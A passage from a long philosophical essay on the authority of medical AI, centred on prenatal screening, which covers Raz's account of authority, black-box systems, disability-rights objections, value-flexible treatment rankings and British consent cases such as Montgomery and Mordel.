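Even if a system made patients better off, it would not follow that they should obey it. In an influential account of practical authority, developed chiefly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a directive binds someone if they are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by trying to judge those reasons directly. He made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

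Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes wants to keep his eyesight and avoid fainting from low blood sugar. He is bad at guessing his insulin dose and a program is good at calculating it, so he serves his own aims better by taking the calculated dose. He also should not average the program's figure with his own, because if his guesses are much worse, including them will usually make the dose less accurate. Raz meant this when he said that a directive replaces a person's own reasons and is not just one more reason to weigh.

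Any authority a machine has over a patient must rest on the patient's own reasons. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a chemotherapy drug would slightly raise a violinist's chance of surviving cancer. The drug often leaves patients with numb fingers, and she would accept a slightly lower chance of survival to keep playing. If the program recommends whatever maximises survival, obeying it would go against her own reasons, even though every figure it gave her was right.

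The exception about deciding for oneself covers a different case. Many women with early breast cancer can have either the whole breast removed or only the lump, followed by radiotherapy, and their chance of survival is about the same either way. Even if a program could predict better than a woman herself which operation she would be happier with, she might still reasonably insist on choosing, as most people would about whom to marry. She might also ask the program or her surgeon to choose, and then change her mind before the operation.

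Raz does not say how to weigh the value of deciding for oneself against the value of deciding well, so people can accept his account and still disagree about hard cases. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz makes authority too easy to acquire. A financial expert might manage someone's pension far better than its owner, but that does not entitle the expert to give orders about it. If Darwall is right, a machine with good results would still need something more, such as the patient's agreement, to have authority.

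Both conditions must be met separately for each person. A hospital can tell its junior doctors to follow a program's reading of a scan, and they may have good reason to comply. That gives the program some authority over the doctors but none over the pregnant woman.

Raz also considered whether authorities lose their force when they are clearly wrong, and he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. In a long sum, a small error may be obvious at a glance, while an error of thousands may be found only by adding up all the figures again. A patient can refuse an absurd instruction and still benefit from relying on the system. But the Sheffield program's figure of 1 in 570 was a great mistake without being a clear one, so a woman who deferred to the program would have had no reason to make an exception.

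### Systems that cannot give reasons

Raz also holds that people must be able to find out that an authority meets the conditions. This is difficult with a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. Some writers conclude that medicine should use only systems that can explain their outputs.

Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful testing of accuracy should count for more than an explanation, since a plausible explanation can be false. He argued that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

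Flecainide, the heart drug that Utah officials wanted to remove from the chatbot's list, is a good example of how an explanation can mislead doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning of sudden death, and flecainide suppresses them, so doctors gave it to prevent deaths. Around 1990, a large American trial compared flecainide and a similar drug with a placebo, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

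A case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015 suggests that greater accuracy is not enough to give a machine authority. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care straight away. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same rule in a form they could not read.

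London's position is still defensible after this example, but only with a stricter definition of accuracy. The models accurately predicted deaths under the care that patients were then getting. Nobody had tested how accurately they could identify patients who would be safe at home, and a trial of that use would have been the right test. But a trial might have revealed the problem through the deaths of people with asthma, whereas reading the rule revealed it without putting patients at risk.

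Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), argue that trust in an opaque system can be justified by the reliability of the whole process, including how its makers checked it, whether its results hold up when conditions change, its record in use and the judgement of experts. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing an output that nobody can explain, but this is not enough to justify acting on it, because someone still has to consider what would be good for the patient.

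A patient can contest a good deal about a verdict without knowing the reasons for it, which partly answers the objection that even a reliable system leaves her unable to challenge it. She can check whether the clinic entered her age and measurements correctly, and ask whether anyone tested the program on women like her and how it tends to go wrong. In Nottingham, Wesson and Everson did not need to understand the laboratory's methods to ask whether the full analysis might give a different result, but they did need a truthful answer.

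The patient cannot challenge the step from correct data to the verdict. If a doctor recommends against an operation because he thinks her heart is too weak, she can reply that a cardiologist tested it last month and found it normal. If a network gives only a score, she does not know whether her heart affected it. Doctors are sometimes wrong about why they made a recommendation, and a language model's fluent explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Even so, a doctor who hears about the cardiologist's test can reconsider immediately.

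London's argument works best as a defence of epistemic authority. If a program has a long record of being right about scans, a woman has reason to believe its result even without an explanation. The objection about contesting a verdict is much stronger when the verdict takes effect automatically, for example by refusing her a further test, because she can't ignore it as she could ignore advice.

### An oracle that is never wrong

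A hypothetical machine instantly answers any question about a fetus's present condition, without a blood sample or needle. It is never wrong, and everyone knows this. By stipulation, it judges better than clinicians.

The oracle would give women no false alarms and miss no cases of Down's syndrome. Nobody would miscarry because of amniocentesis. The couples in Dublin and Nottingham would have learned that their babies' chromosomes were normal. Human review could introduce errors but could not improve the oracle's answers. Its lack of explanations would not matter, at least for deciding what to believe.

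It would also remove the need for a cut-off, which exists because tests are uncertain and some are dangerous. With no risk of miscarriage, the harm side of the earlier formula for amniocentesis disappears, so Anna and Beth no longer differ about whether the test is too risky. But each woman must still judge B, the value of finding out. Anna would use the answer to prepare, and Beth might use it to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. A third woman might prefer not to know until the birth, so for her B could be negative.

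A health service would also have to choose which conditions to ask the oracle about. Every fetus has genetic variants, many of them trivial, and an infallible list of all of them could frighten parents without helping them. The oracle could not determine which conditions to include, because how serious a condition must be to justify asking about it is not a fact about any fetus.

The oracle could confirm that a fetus has Down's syndrome, but how the child will live depends partly on schooling, medical care, family and luck. Even if the oracle could foresee the child's whole life under each choice the parents could make, two couples with identical forecasts could still reasonably choose differently, since they may disagree about disability, about termination, or about what they owe the children they already have.

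Even an oracle that could predict which choice each woman would later be glad she had made might not settle the decision for her. Its predictions would use her own reasons, which seems the best case for obeying it, but the choice may change those reasons. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that becoming a parent can alter what a person cares about in ways they cannot foresee. A woman who continues the pregnancy may come to love the child and be glad she did, but she might also have been glad if she had ended it. The oracle could correctly predict both, and she would still have to choose between them.

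Raz's exception still applies even when one choice would clearly leave a woman happier. She might want to make the decision herself even if she knew that the oracle would choose better, and she might resent a correct decision that somebody else made for her. She could also decide to follow the oracle, which would give it the authority that its accuracy alone did not.

Other steps would not require such a choice. If the oracle found a heart defect in a fetus whose parents had already said they wanted surgery, it could book the surgeon without asking them again.

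## Whose values decide after a prenatal finding

The oracle could book the surgeon without asking the parents again because they had already said what they wanted. Many couples do not yet know what they want when they receive a diagnosis, and they still have to work that out even if the diagnosis is correct.

One difficulty is that parents must choose whether to continue or end the pregnancy knowing only a range of possible outcomes. Horn, Hall and Lucassen, in *Ethical considerations in prenatal genomic testing*, point out that a genetic change known to cause disease in early childhood may affect one child severely and another mildly, and that some people who carry it never become ill. Parents may have only days or weeks to decide, partly because the law limits when a termination can take place.

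Even with perfect forecasts, people would disagree about how much of the hardship in a disabled person's life comes from the condition and how much from schools and employers. Some think parents should welcome whatever child they have, while others think parents should prevent any serious hardship they can foresee. People also disagree about the moral status of the fetus, meaning how much its life counts compared with a newborn's. Two women can accept everything a geneticist tells them about Down's syndrome and make different decisions without either making a medical mistake. One might rule out a termination because she thinks a fetus counts as much as a newborn, while the other might end her pregnancy at 13 weeks because she thinks moral status develops gradually during pregnancy.

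### Two aims of screening

A health service may offer prenatal screening so that women can make informed choices about their pregnancies, or so that fewer children have serious conditions. In *Prenatal Testing*, Resta (2021) describes the goals as still controversial, with public health, patients' rights and disability activism among the competing interests. Zmijanović and Gall write in *Ethical Dilemmas and Challenges in the Application of Prenatal Diagnostics* that many health systems see prenatal diagnosis partly as a way to reduce severe malformations and genetic disease. They ask where legitimate care becomes covert eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children or which children are born.

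The two aims can lead to opposite judgements of the same programme. The table shows a hypothetical programme that diagnoses Down's syndrome in 100 pregnancies a year.

| What happens | If the aim is informed choice | If the aim is fewer affected births |
|---|---|---|
| Women get better information about life with Down's syndrome, and terminations fall from 80 to 60 | Probably an improvement | A worse result |
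| Ten women have the test only to prepare for the birth | A success | Money spent to no effect |
| Midwives stop mentioning that women can decline, and more women accept | A failure | An improvement |
| A woman ends her pregnancy because she misunderstood the diagnosis | A serious failure | A success |

Under the first aim, the number of terminations does not measure the quality of the service. Whether the service did well by the women in the North Thames audit who continued their pregnancies depends on what they understood. The share of women who feel well informed is a better measure, although people can feel well informed and be wrong.

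A public health service that aims to offer choice still has to decide which choices to pay for. If choice were all that mattered, the NHS would find it hard to explain why it screens for Down's syndrome but not for eye colour. The obvious explanation is that it has limited money and spends it on serious conditions. *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide* notes, in a comparison with prenatal testing, that a rule allowing tests only for certain conditions contains a judgement about which conditions justify ending a pregnancy. A public service has to make that judgement, but it does not have to count terminations as successes or list the costs of children who were never born among its savings.

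### Non-directive counselling

In non-directive counselling, a professional explains the finding and the options and helps the woman think about them without recommending a choice. Horn and colleagues describe this approach as central to prenatal diagnosis in modern democracies. It follows from the aim of informed choice, because a counsellor who recommends for or against a termination relies on values the woman may not share. Genetic counsellors also adopted it partly to distance their profession from eugenics.

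Counsellors can be neutral about values and still give firm advice about evidence. Counsellors in Dublin and Nottingham could have urged the two couples to wait for the full laboratory result without favouring continuing or ending the pregnancy.

Many people doubt that anyone can be neutral even about values. A counsellor with half an hour has to choose which facts to mention, in what order and in what words. If the finding is Down's syndrome, she could truthfully begin with heart surgery and early dementia, which is common in people with the condition, or with schools, friendships and adult life. Zmijanović and Gall warn that the way a doctor presents a finding can decide the outcome, since a gloomy account puts pressure on the woman and an overly reassuring one hides risks. Offering a test also suggests that the condition is worth looking for.

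Counsellors may not know much about disabled people's lives, either. *Genetic Testing and the Rush to Perfection*, a report by the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, found that American genetic counsellors face few requirements to learn about disability as a social or cultural matter. It also found that testing companies increasingly hire counsellors directly, so some work for employers with an interest in more testing.

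Some women ask the counsellor, "What would you do?" If the counsellor refuses to answer, the woman may feel abandoned, but an answer may sway her decision. Horn and colleagues favour a conversation to which both the professional and the patient bring information and values, though they accept that pregnancy leaves little time for one.

A description of a condition probably cannot be perfectly neutral, but some descriptions are fairer than others. A hospital could show its description to parents who continued an affected pregnancy and to parents who ended one. If both groups think it is fair, it is probably about as neutral as it can be.

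### The disability-rights objection

Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch set out the best-known disability-rights criticism of prenatal testing in a 1999 report for the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. Part of their complaint was that parents often decide on the basis of misinformation about disabled people's lives. Better information would answer that part. The more controversial part, which philosophers call the expressivist objection, would remain even if every parent were well informed. Campbell and Stramondo (2023), in *Expressed Ableism*, reduce it to two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

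1. Choosing against a disability sends a disrespectful message about people who have it.
2. People have a moral reason not to send such messages.
3. So they have a moral reason not to choose against a disability.

The conclusion is modest because other reasons could outweigh this one. *Hostile environments?* quotes the philosopher Susan Wendell, who put the message as "we do not want any more like you". Asch emphasised that a single trait stands in for the whole child. Parents who were looking forward to a baby learn one fact about it, and that fact replaces everything else they might have learned.

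#### Does the choice send a message?

If the message has to be deliberate, the first premise is nearly always false, because hardly anyone ends a pregnancy to tell disabled people something. The premise could instead mean that the choice reveals a low opinion of disabled people. The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that a decision expresses a judgement only if a person must hold that judgement to be motivated to make the decision, or to make it rationally. A couple might end a pregnancy because their marriage is under strain or they cannot afford the care, and still regard disabled people as their equals.

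Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, answers that a couple's actual reasons matter more than the reasons they might have had. If a man skips his uncle's birthday party because he can't stand his uncle, it doesn't matter that he could have missed it for work. This is fair, but the premise then applies only to couples who look down on disabled people, and anyone making the objection would need evidence of how common they are.

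An act can also have a public meaning the person did not intend. Someone who burns a flag as an artistic comment can't complain if onlookers take offence. *Prenatal Diagnosis, Personal Identity, and Disability* (2000) replies that terminations after prenatal tests do not work like signs in a language, so they send no particular message. That seems right about private decisions, which couples make for many different reasons and most people never hear about. It is less convincing about a national programme, which names the conditions it looks for and publishes its reasons. Magnusson also thinks the objection has more force against public programmes than against individual parents.

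Another reply separates the condition from the person. Doctors try to prevent cancer without insulting people who have it. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* points out that health services encourage women to take folic acid to prevent spina bifida and similar conditions, without implying anything about the worth of people who have them. But folic acid lets a woman have the same baby in better health, whereas a termination prevents that child from existing. No procedure can remove the extra chromosome from a child with Down's syndrome and leave the child otherwise unchanged.

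Magnusson adds that some people do not regard their condition as a misfortune. On the American island of Martha's Vineyard in the late 19th century, about 1 baby in 155 was deaf. Hearing residents commonly knew sign language, and deafness carried little stigma. Many deaf people today consider themselves members of a culture. Buchanan and his co-authors accept that there is a deaf culture but doubt that there is a comparable one for Down's syndrome.

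#### Does the message wrong anyone?

Timothy Murphy, another philosopher, disputes the second premise. He argues that when other people choose not to have a disabled child, disabled people can still form relationships, study, travel and receive support, so the choice does them no harm that would justify restricting it. Legal protection for disabled people has grown during the decades in which prenatal testing spread.

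Magnusson replies that a state can wrong people without making them materially worse off. A government that provided separate washrooms for white and black citizens would treat black citizens as inferiors even if the washrooms were equal in number and quality. He imagines a state that offers prenatal tests for achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism. Many people with achondroplasia take pride in their community, and much of their disadvantage comes from stigma and badly designed surroundings. If the state cannot justify the tests on the basis of the child's welfare, people with dwarfism can reasonably conclude that it would prefer a society without them.

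The argument is much weaker for a condition such as Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. Parents in such cases have a strong interest in avoiding a short life of great suffering. Down's syndrome falls between the two. Ramps and laws can't remove the learning disability, but how well people with the condition live depends a great deal on others.

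Heidi Crowter, who has Down's syndrome, brought a similar complaint to court over the law in England, Wales and Scotland, which allows termination after 24 weeks if there is a substantial risk that the child would be seriously handicapped. She argued that this rule discriminates against people like her, and the Court of Appeal in London ruled against her in 2022. The judges recognised that many disabled people would be upset by the rule and might think it implied that their lives had less value, but held that this perception alone did not interfere with her human rights. The ruling does not settle whether the rule is insulting.

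Campbell and Stramondo would stop asking what message a practice sends and ask instead whether it leads to worse treatment of disabled people and whether contempt for them motivates it. These plainer questions seem an improvement. A woman who ends a pregnancy because she has no one to help her has not necessarily wronged disabled people, but they have a definite reason to object when a ministry advertises screening as a way to save on special schools.

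Asch supported legal abortion and wanted to change how professionals talk to parents without reducing parents' options. Opponents of abortion also use her argument. EPPC (2023), a conservative think tank in Washington, quotes her in an argument about terminations for fetal disability. Her argument supports a ban only if they add a premise she did not accept, about the fetus or the limits of a woman's rights.

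### Religious objections and the liberal view

Zmijanović and Gall explain that Catholic ethics accepts prenatal diagnosis when it protects the life and health of mother and child, or helps families prepare for treatment or palliative care. It rejects diagnosis used to select which fetuses will live, because it holds that the value of a human life comes from its inherent dignity, not its quality.

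This view is consistent, and the technology doesn't refute it. If a fetus with Down's syndrome has the same right to life as a newborn with Down's syndrome, neither an accurate test nor the mother's informed consent can justify ending its life. A more accurate program could save babies who need heart surgery, but it could also lead to more terminations by finding more affected pregnancies. Catholics can also offer practical help to parents who continue the pregnancy. Zmijanović and Gall recommend prenatal hospices, which support families when a baby is likely to die around birth, along with suitable schools, transport and parental benefits. Supporters of abortion rights have reason to want these too, since a woman who ends a pregnancy only because no school would take her child had poor options.

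Other religious traditions set different limits on termination. Many Muslim jurists permit it for a serious fetal condition within about 120 days of conception, and Jewish law traditionally gives the fetus a lower status than the pregnant woman.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at a meeting in the Vatican that some decisions must never be delegated, and that those affecting human life, freedom and the use of force need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. A fuller account, TVN24's *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji*, gives his examples as military target lists and border-control databases. He did not discuss prenatal care, although he had written to a congress in Rome on AI and medicine the year before.

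The two halves of Leo's statement have different consequences in medicine. A rule against delegating any decision that affects life would prohibit automatic defibrillators, but a rule requiring human oversight might allow them, because doctors and engineers can review how the devices perform.

Human oversight also doesn't settle whether a termination is right. If a woman receives a confirmed diagnosis, talks to several doctors, thinks for a week and ends her pregnancy, humans have made every important decision, but the termination is still wrong under Catholic teaching. A liberal could fully endorse Leo's sentence about oversight and take the human to be the pregnant woman.

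On the liberal view, the pregnant woman should decide because the pregnancy takes place in her body, she will live with the consequences, and reasonable people disagree about the status of the fetus. Her right to decide does not make whatever she decides morally right. British law partly reflects this view. *Ethical issues in prenatal genetic diagnosis* (Horn, Hall and Lucassen, 2022), guidance for British clinicians, states that the fetus has no legal rights until birth, so consent to testing must come from the woman. It adds that a termination generally also needs two doctors' approval. Poland and Malta allow termination only in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to the woman's life.

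Religious critics object that leaving the decision to each woman is not neutral, because nobody would let parents decide whether a newborn has a right to life. They are right that the liberal position takes a side, since it denies that the state may act on the belief that a fetus has full moral status. But a ban also takes a side, and it makes a woman who rejects that belief carry the pregnancy to term. More accurate testing cannot resolve this disagreement, so software built to identify the right choice for every woman would have to assume an answer.

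### How a report can favour one choice

Software can influence a woman's decision without recommending anything. The English cut-off implies a view about how bad a miscarriage is compared with a missed diagnosis. Choosing which conditions to report also involves a value judgment. For example, a laboratory that does cell-free DNA tests could report unusual numbers of X or Y chromosomes or set its software to ignore them. Leaving a condition out can be the better choice. Horn and colleagues explain that most professional guidelines advise against looking for or reporting diseases that start in adulthood and can't be prevented or treated, partly because the child may later prefer not to know. Somebody still has to decide what to leave out, and a default setting can apply that decision to a whole country.

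The wording of a risk also matters. Suppose a 30-year-old woman has a calculated 1 in 150 chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The report could give that figure, give her a 99.3% chance of having a baby without the condition, or describe her risk as six times the usual figure for her age, which is about 1 in 900. All three are correct, but the last is likely to alarm her most. A fair report would probably include the first two and either leave out the comparison or note that six times a small number can still be small.

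A program that labels conditions "severe" needs a measure of severity. A major heart defect that one operation can repair ranks as more severe than Down's syndrome if the measure is the risk of death without treatment, but less severe if it is the need for lifelong support. Horn and colleagues list life expectancy, available treatments and the intensity of symptoms among the objective criteria, but add that people interpret them differently according to their experience, values and family circumstances. A single ranking hides the choice between measures, whereas a report could give the facts for each one and leave out the word "severe".

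A report's omissions can matter as much as its contents. A page on Down's syndrome might accurately list heart defects, thyroid disease, hearing loss and dementia but never mention how long people with the condition usually live. A cheerful page with photographs of children at school might leave out the operations. Asch's complaint that one trait hides the rest of the child applies to the first page, but the second is also inadequate for a woman who needs to know what care her child will require.

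Doctors and leaflets can slant information in all these ways, but software makes the slant harder to notice. Anokwuru, Nwuzoh and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating algorithmic tools in reproductive health*, warn that people may passively accept outputs that look objective or clinically authoritative. A woman can hear disapproval in a consultant's voice and discount it, but a printed category gives her no such clue. A biased template also affects everyone who receives it, not just one counsellor's patients. But disability groups, parents and doctors can read a template before it is used, and one correction fixes it everywhere.

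Language models lose much of that advantage because they write a new answer each time. A frightened woman who asks what will be wrong with her baby may get a list of illnesses, while a woman who asks what her child's life will be like may get a more balanced account of the same diagnosis. A hospital could check for this before using a model by asking about one condition in many tones and counting how often each important fact appears in the answers.

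### McDougall's argument for flexible values

In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) proposed a remedy for values hidden in software, using Watson for Oncology as an example. IBM built this system with cancer specialists in New York. It extracted details from a patient's record and sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended) groups. It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning.

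Watson used the same ranking for patients who wanted as much time as possible and for those who, like the violinist in the previous section, would give up some time for something else. Patients couldn't tell from the ranking that it depended on a value. McDougall feared that medicine, after decades of moving away from "doctor knows best", would drift into a computer version of it. She also thought it was too late to discuss a patient's values once the list appeared, because the patient would be reacting to a ranking based on someone else's priorities. She called for "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's own goals determine the order.

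A small example shows how this could work. Treatment A gives a patient an 80% chance of surviving five years and a 40% chance of permanently numb fingers. Treatment B gives a 76% chance of survival and a 5% chance of numbness. Let w be the number of percentage points of survival she would give up to avoid certain numbness. The scores are:

A = 80 − 0.40w

B = 76 − 0.05w

If she would give up 5 points, A scores 78 and B scores 75.75, so the program ranks A first. If she is the violinist and would give up 20, A scores 72 and B scores 75, so it ranks B first. The order changes at about 11.4 points. The medical predictions are the same in both cases. A system that ranked by survival alone would have set w to zero without asking her.

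Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, respond that Watson was built to support decisions, and that doctors and patients kept the authority to make them. A patient who dislikes the top option can take the second. But they concede that Watson supported doctors by producing its own ranked list, and that doctors could use the list in many ways, from glancing at it to simply following it. A busy clinic could come to follow the list without ever deciding to.

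Their chapter also gives evidence that local preferences get into such a list. In a study in Thailand, Watson's recommendations matched those of local oncologists in 83% of cases overall but only 78% of stomach cancer cases, partly because the doctors preferred guidelines from outside the United States. Agreement with doctors is a poor test of whether a system respects patients, since doctors may overlook the same things.

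Another reply is that engineers can build what McDougall asks for, and she agrees. She objects to a particular design, and thinks a well-designed system could prompt doctors and patients to discuss goals they often skip now. A program could also learn what patients with similar priorities chose and whether they were later satisfied, though it would still have to check its prediction with each patient. Researchers could test whether patients who use such a system end up with options that match the values they stated beforehand, as they already do for leaflets and videos designed to help patients choose.

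Prenatal decisions are harder to fit into this design than cancer treatment. The violinist can trade survival against numbness, but a woman who believes that termination is killing excludes it rather than giving it a large negative score that some forecast could outweigh. The program would need to let her remove an option and then stop mentioning it. Other women discover what they value only while they are deciding, so a questionnaire on the day of the result may record their shock more than their values. The questions can also be leading, such as "How much burden could your family cope with?", which implies that the child will be a burden.

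Society may also refuse to accommodate some preferences. A program that adapted to every preference would help a couple end a pregnancy because the fetus was a girl, which many countries forbid doctors to do. Public rules therefore have to settle which options a program may present, and those rules need to be justified publicly so that people with the conditions concerned can challenge the reasons. Within those rules, a program could ask a woman whether she wants to compare options, prepare for a birth or learn nothing more, and show her only what she asked for.

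## Consent to the test and to the use of AI

Asking a woman what she wants to know before showing her anything is part of getting her informed consent. Philosophers and lawyers usually divide informed consent into five elements. The patient must be capable of making the decision. Someone must give her the relevant information, and she must understand it. Her choice must be voluntary, free of coercion and manipulation. She must also authorise what happens next, which takes more than not objecting.

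A refusal can be flawed in the same ways as consent. A woman who turns down the combined test because she thinks it involves a needle in the abdomen has not made an informed choice.

### The test, the analysis and the unreviewed decision

A hospital that uses AI may need to ask a patient three questions: whether she wants the test, whether software may analyse it, and whether the software's conclusion may take effect without a clinician reviewing her case.

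Suppose Clara is 20 weeks pregnant and wants the anomaly scan because a heart defect in the baby would affect where she gives birth. She is happy for software to take the measurements and flag anything suspicious, but she also wants a sonographer to look at the baby's heart. If the hospital asks only whether she agrees to the scan, it learns nothing about her views on AI. If it adds to the consent form that AI "helps to analyse" the images, she can truthfully agree to that too and still object if the hospital sends her home on the software's result without anyone looking at the images.

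Trusting software to judge a prenatal scan normal does not amount to consenting to the scan. A woman may trust the software and still not want the scan because she would rather not know the result.

| Question | What the patient needs to know | What happens if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Does she want the test? | What it can find, how often it is wrong, what she may have to decide afterwards | Her antenatal care continues without it |
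| May software analyse it? | What the software does and how well it works for women like her | A person does the analysis, if one is available |
| May the result take effect unreviewed? | That nobody will check her case, and which errors could go unnoticed | A clinician reviews it, perhaps after a wait |

A woman who accepts the combined test also lets software end her screening for chromosomal conditions if her calculated chance is low, and her midwife does not ask for separate consent to this. This seems acceptable, because nobody expects a midwife to do the calculation by hand. Asking separately matters more when a patient expects a person's judgement and will not get it.

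### Montgomery and material risks

Until 2015, British courts largely let the medical profession decide how much to tell patients. A doctor who did not disclose a risk was usually not liable if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court changed this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*.

Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which made it more likely that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The chance was 9 to 10% for diabetic mothers. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk because serious harm to the baby was much less likely, and because the obstetrician thought women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean that was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and Montgomery's son was born with cerebral palsy.

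The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would. The duty does not apply in emergencies when the patient cannot decide, or when disclosing the information would seriously damage the patient's health.

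The court set no percentage above which a risk becomes material. A 0.11% risk of miscarriage from amniocentesis could matter a great deal to Anna, the woman in the earlier example who conceived after years of fertility treatment. A doctor who knows her history should tell her about the risk, even if other patients would consider it unimportant.

The case did not involve software, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI. If a program misses more fetal heart defects in heavier women, a heavier woman would probably want to know, so this looks like a material risk. A hospital's use of a program is not in itself a risk. An unaided reading by a sonographer might count as a reasonable alternative, but in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the same court held that doctors decide, using professional judgement, which alternatives are reasonable. A hospital might therefore not have to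 offer an unaided reading if responsible doctors considered it inferior.

### "Downs Screening Declined"

*Mordel v Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Jay, 2019), an English High Court judgment, shows how consent to the combined test can fail even when a patient has received all the information. Edyta Mordel, a 28-year-old whose first language was Polish, accepted the test in June 2014 at her first appointment with her midwife, who explained it and gave her the NHS booklet.

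Mordel went for the scan on 22 July. The sonographer did not remember her and could only describe her usual routine, which the judge found she had followed. The sonographer asked, "Do you want the screening for Down's syndrome?" Mordel said no. The sonographer said she would just do a dating scan and check the baby, and Mordel did not respond. The sonographer then chose "Down's syndrome screening declined" from a drop-down menu. The exchange probably took about ten seconds.

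Mordel believed she was having the screening. When she later read "Downs Screening Declined" in her notes, she thought it meant the sonographer had ruled out Down's syndrome. No letter arrived with a result, and she took that as good news. In August her midwife did not ask why there was no result, although there was still time for the quadruple test. Mordel's son was born with Down's syndrome in January 2015.

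The judge accepted the sonographer's account of the conversation and Mordel's account of what she had wanted. He concluded that Mordel had not taken in the question and had answered "no" without thinking. This made the case hard, because the hospital could point out that she knew what the test was for and knew that a result should follow.

Jay held that a sonographer must make sure a refusal is informed, just as she must for an acceptance. Before the scan, she should check that the woman has discussed screening with a midwife and has the booklet, and ask a few brief questions to check that she understands what the screening involves and what it is for. Telling a patient "we are not doing the screening" is not enough, because a first-time mother may stay silent whatever she thinks. The midwife had also fallen short, since one simple question in August would have revealed the mistake.

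The hospital argued that asking again might make a woman feel she had made the wrong choice. This was a reasonable worry, because under national standards at the time, staff were not supposed to make women feel they ought to accept screening. The judge answered that staff can check whether a woman understands the test without asking her to justify her decision. He also noticed that, because the sonographer asked everyone the same question whatever they had told the midwife, a woman who had declined screening and then said "yes" by mistake might have had the neck measurement against her wishes.

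The judge applied the older test of whether responsible professionals could logically defend what the staff had done, and called *Montgomery* "not central". He also had to decide what Mordel would have done with a higher-chance result. He concluded that she would probably have had an invasive test and ended the pregnancy, though he found it implausible that she would have compared her exact chance with the risk of miscarriage. He added that nothing in his judgment meant that the birth of a child with Down's syndrome must be unwelcome.

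No AI was involved in Mordel's case. The computer menu had an entry for women who declined screening but none for women who accepted it. The judge treated the entry as good evidence that Mordel had said "no", but it did not show that she had understood the question. Similarly, a tick in a box marked "I agree to the use of AI" would not show that a patient had understood what she was agreeing to. A very simple program could have helped Mordel by alerting staff that she had accepted screening in June but apparently declined it in July. The hospital later introduced a similar safeguard that did not need AI, under which staff were to offer the quadruple test to every woman who had no result at 16 weeks.

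### Routine offers and informed choice

Mordel did not get the routine test she wanted, but critics of prenatal screening more often worry about women who are tested without really choosing it. If a midwife mentions screening between a blood pressure check and a urine sample, a woman may assume that sensible mothers accept. The cell-free DNA test could make this worse, because taking a blood sample carries no risk of miscarriage and so she has less reason to stop and think.

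Kater-Kuipers and colleagues (2018) found in *Ethics of routine* that writers use the word "routinisation" for several different worries, including poorly informed choices, social pressure to take part, and harm to disabled people. They concluded that the main arguments against the cell-free DNA test based on these worries lacked support. They still saw a problem with explaining tests as the number of conditions covered grows, and thought that women have a real choice only if continuing an affected pregnancy is a practical option.

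Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001), in *A measure of informed choice*, proposed a way to measure some of this. Their questionnaire tests what a woman knows about the screening test and records whether her attitude to having it is positive or negative. Her choice counts as informed if she has good knowledge and acts in line with her attitude. By this measure, Mordel did not make an informed choice, however well she understood the test, because she wanted it and did not have it.

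The measure also shows why high uptake is hard to interpret. The table gives invented figures for two hospitals, each with 1,000 well-informed women, 700 of whom want the test. One hospital does the test during an ordinary visit, and the other requires a separate appointment.

| | Ordinary visit | Separate appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Want the test and have it | 680 | 560 |
| Want the test but do not have it | 20 | 140 |
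| Do not want the test but have it | 120 | 30 |
| Do not want the test and do not have it | 180 | 270 |
| Total who have the test | 800 | 590 |
| Total who act in line with their attitude | 860 | 830 |

The separate appointment spares 90 women a test they did not want, but 120 others miss a test they wanted, perhaps because they could not get time off work. Making a test less convenient is therefore a poor way to protect choice. A better way would be to keep the ordinary visit and make declining as easy as accepting.

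The questionnaire does not measure pressure, though, so researchers would have to ask about it separately. A woman may form a positive attitude to the test because her midwife offered it as a matter of course, and she will still count as having made an informed choice.

### Explaining a test for hundreds of conditions

A midwife can describe Down's, Edwards' and Patau's syndromes in one appointment. Describing a panel of 100 conditions, at three minutes each, would take five hours, and the pregnant woman would remember little of it.

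In *Generic Consent for Genetic Screening* (1994), Elias and Annas proposed that doctors explain the general kinds of result a panel can produce instead of describing each disease. A woman might hear that some conditions are fatal in infancy, that some have mild or unpredictable effects, and that some results will be impossible to interpret. She could then accept the whole panel or, in a more flexible version, only some kinds of result.

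A general explanation can include one sentence on the overall chance of a false alarm, which 100 separate explanations would probably leave out. If each of the 100 tests has a false positive rate of only 0.05% and their errors are independent, about 5% of women carrying an unaffected fetus will get at least one false alarm. Most women would surely want to know that before giving blood.

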